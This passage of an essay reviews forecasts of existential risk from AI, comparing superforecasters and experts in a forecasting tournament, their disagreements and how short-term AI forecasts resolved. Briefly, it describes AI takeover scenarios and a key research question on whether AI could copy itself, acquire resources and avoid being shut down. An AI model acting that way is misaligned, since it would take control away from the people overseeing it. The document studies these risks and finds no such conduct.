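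Participants could win money for accurate forecasts up to 2030 and for explanations that helped others. The organisers couldn't score forecasts for later dates in time to pay for them, so they instead rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the definitions. A catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. These are the median probabilities for 2100, with AI experts answering about AI and nuclear experts about nuclear weapons:

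| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. If we treat the medians as one person's forecasts, about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 2% of nuclear ones. This seems sensible, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors in unbombed places, whereas a hostile superintelligence might pursue them. Whether a forecaster considers AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons can therefore depend on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction.

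The organisers' summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, emphasises that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. That is true in percentage points, but the experts' extinction estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear weapons. Much of the disagreement was therefore not specific to AI.

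The groups disagreed less about priorities than about probabilities. When Hadshar and the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Why the debate changed so few minds

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion barely moved either side. They find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence. It would be less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will show they were wrong. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, which fits this explanation but could equally happen without bias. Someone who thinks only a superintelligence would be deadly, and that none will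 exist for twenty years, should also give alarming forecasts only for the distant future.

Some participants gave more mundane reasons in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. They recalled hurried notes, teammates they knew only by username, and feedback that took more than a week to arrive. One wished that people could have talked on calls. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

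The experts who took part were an unusual group. About 42% of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts could still be right, and their 3% estimate for the chance of extinction from AI is close to the 5% in Grace's much broader survey, though both groups could share a bias.

The format of a question can change people's estimates so much that it hides any effect of fear. The organisers also surveyed members of the public, and a reader noticed that the estimates were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. The odds version included examples of very unlikely events, which may account for much of the difference. Experts who already have a considered view are presumably harder to sway. But we can learn very little about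 how afraid the college graduates were from their 2% estimate for extinction from AI, which seemed so close to the experts' figure.

### Pessimism about unrelated dangers

Clancy found a better test for a general tendency to expect disaster. The tournament asked how likely it was that a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption, would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. AI has no obvious bearing on this risk, but the third of participants most worried about AI put the chance at 0.14%, compared with 0.01% among the least worried third.

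A 14-fold difference is hard to explain without some general pessimism or optimism. Clancy thinks the pessimists are more likely to be wrong, because people who overestimate catastrophes have a reason to study them for a living, and that work gives them little feedback. Superforecasters who are too optimistic lose points until they improve. He also can't see why people who underestimate catastrophes would be drawn to forecasting tournaments or do well in them.

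A plausible reason, though, is that superforecasters earn their title mostly on questions about the next year or two, when usually nothing dramatic happens. Someone who always expects little change will do well on those questions but badly on the rare ones that matter most here, and more short tournaments would not correct the habit.

The worried participants may also have known more about volcanoes. In 2018 Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated from the geological record that the very largest eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years. That gives a chance of 78/17,000, or 0.46%, between 2022 and 2100. Nobody knows what fraction of these eruptions would ruin enough harvests to kill a tenth of humanity today. If a third would, the probability is about 0.15%, almost exactly the worried group's forecast. If one in fifty would, it is about 0.01%, and the other group was right. The correlation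 therefore shows that at least one group was generally biased or knew much less than the other, but we can't tell which.

Clancy has two further reasons for preferring the superforecasters. One is that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risks themselves. Among the experts, the best fifth at this put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 1.1%, and the worst fifth put it at 32%. He takes skill at predicting others' forecasts as a sign of understanding the opposing arguments.

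I find this less persuasive. Suppose nine people think the risk is 1%, one thinks it is 30%, and each assumes that the others agree with them. The nine will predict their colleagues' views almost perfectly and the tenth will do terribly, whatever the true risk is. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI did overestimate how worried everyone else was, as we would expect if they assumed others agreed with them. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and many of them had been discussing forecasts together for years.

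His other reason is the experts' track record, though there is little of it. For a report published in 2014, Gary Ackerman and colleagues asked futurists and biosecurity specialists how likely various groups were to attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Clancy added up the answers and found that the low estimates implied 1.23 attacks, the middle estimates 2.75 and the high estimates 5.4. There was apparently one attack. This is weak evidence that the forecasts leaned towards fear, because even if 2.75 had been the correct expectation, there would have been about a one in four chance of one attack or none.

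### What worried and unworried experts disagree about

In spring 2023 some of the tournament's organisers brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this method adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts recommended by people in effective altruism. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks they read, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

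| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap was wide partly because the organisers had looked for people whose views were far apart, so these figures don't represent experts in general. The organisers also defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

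Both the sceptics and the concerned group expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed mostly about what would follow and how fast. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave a similar 30%.

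A sceptic who gives such an outcome a 30% chance is hardly engaging in wishful thinking. The groups seem instead to have chosen different reference classes. Sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents once humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues report that sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments, which the concerned group gave more weight.

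Public arguments about AI show a similar pattern. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the reasons for them, from interviews on the *Lex Fridman* podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists. On extinction, the two sides mostly accepted the same current facts but disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun thinks people will develop countermeasures as AI improves gradually, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be irreversible.

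This makes it unlikely that the argument is really about values. But fear or hope could affect which causal story a person finds convincing. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about their speakers' motives, and podcast guests give the reasons they think will persuade listeners.

Some experts may be unworried simply because they don't know the arguments that AI is dangerous. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and safety specialists. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool people can switch off if it goes wrong, and another that sees it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the least worried people tended to know the least about AI safety concepts like this.

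This could mean that learning the arguments makes people worried, or that worried people learn the arguments, and the survey can't show which. Only about one in ten people replied, and most of the roughly ten safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship programme. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each side could argue that the other was less informed.

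Field's figures also give a reason not to read concern as a forecast. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. They may think the risk is exaggerated but still large enough to work on.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

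By 2025 the first of the tournament's questions had answers, 38 out of 172. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
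| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Their median date for AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI reached it in July 2025, about three years after the forecasts.

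The four results all depended on how fast language models improved, so they aren't four independent mistakes. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by about 24.6 to 9.7, or 2.5 to one. This is modest evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but it isn't evidence that they were right about extinction.

Other forecasters had also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on the MATH benchmark a year later. Their central forecast was about 13%, but the result was 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute has since started its panel of experts, and in 2026 it said that recent benchmark results suggested the panel's median member was also substantially underestimating progress.

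Forecasters sometimes overestimate technology, and those in the tournament were far too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

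Hope may explain the errors about green technology, because most people want it to succeed. It doesn't explain the errors about AI as easily. Someone excited about AI or afraid of it should have expected high scores, but the forecasters were too cautious and assumed that AI would improve more slowly than it did. People who dread rapid progress might prefer to believe it won't happen, but the group that was more worried about AI made the smaller error.

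The most famous forecast in the other direction is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI automates AI research during 2027, and in one of its two endings AI kills everyone. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, for mid-2025, but the best system at that time scored about 75%. When Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland checked the scenario's measurable predictions early in 2026, they estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, events that the scenario places two years after publication would happen after about three.

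This was a much smaller error than the superforecasters', but the comparison favors *AI 2027*, which was written after three more years of progress and looked only a few months ahead. It presented its scenario as one plausible path, though, and most of its writers thought the events would probably happen somewhat later. The error is in the direction we would expect if fear were involved, but an enthusiast with no fear could also have made it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, yet American hospitals still have a shortage of radiologists. Hinton is now among the most prominent people warning about AI, but he was praising it when he made that forecast.

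Researchers had hoped to learn from the resolved questions whose extinction forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by short-term accuracy and compared their estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields had almost identical accuracy overall, so there was little difference in skill to compare. Many of the 38 questions were also about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and on these, predicting no change was as accurate as the typical participant's forecast.

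So for now, a good short-term record is no reason to prefer either the 0.38% or the 3% estimate. The next large group of questions, including some about AGI, pandemics and the use of nuclear weapons, will resolve in 2030.

### Attempts to reduce bias

Forecasters usually improve by seeing their scores. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary competitions are poorly suited to forecasting extinction because this feedback comes so slowly. Organizers can score people immediately by rewarding them for predicting one another's answers. But nobody has shown that this makes forecasts for 2100 more accurate, and it gives participants who want the prize a reason to work out what the group thinks instead of whether the group is right.

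Combining forecasts has a clearer benefit. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which would place it in about the top sixth of participants. The median still misjudged the pace of AI because most participants made the same error.

Breaking a forecast into parts, as Carlsmith did, can expose assumptions that a single number hides. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, when the same people had given 0.225% without that assumption. If we again treat medians as one person's opinions, then

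0.225% / 1% = 22.5%

is the highest chance of AGI by 2070 that is consistent with both answers. A superforecaster who now thinks AGI by 2070 is nearly certain should therefore raise the extinction estimate to about 1%, more than four times the original, without becoming any more afraid of AI. Breaking up the forecast doesn't show whether 1% is right, but it does show which belief has to change when AI progresses faster than expected.

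In the adversarial collaboration, participants looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how much a good one might matter. Suppose a concerned forecaster starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring result. The result would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. The average is still

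0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

as it has to be, because someone who expects to become less worried should already be less worried.

The best question the two sides found for narrowing their disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The groups' other important questions barely overlapped. The concerned group wanted to know about research on aligning AI with human intentions, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and machines that seek power. Both groups would also have learned a lot from hearing that their own peers had changed their minds, perhaps because they trust their peers' judgement or would rather not disagree with them.

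The concerned group's drop from 25% to 20% seems to be only partly due to their opponents' arguments, because news from outside the project also played a role. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

The sceptics said that theory hadn't persuaded them but that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would. The attack on Hugging Face was a partial demonstration. Asking the same 22 people the original question again would be an easy way to find out whether evidence can change minds after eight weeks of argument did not.
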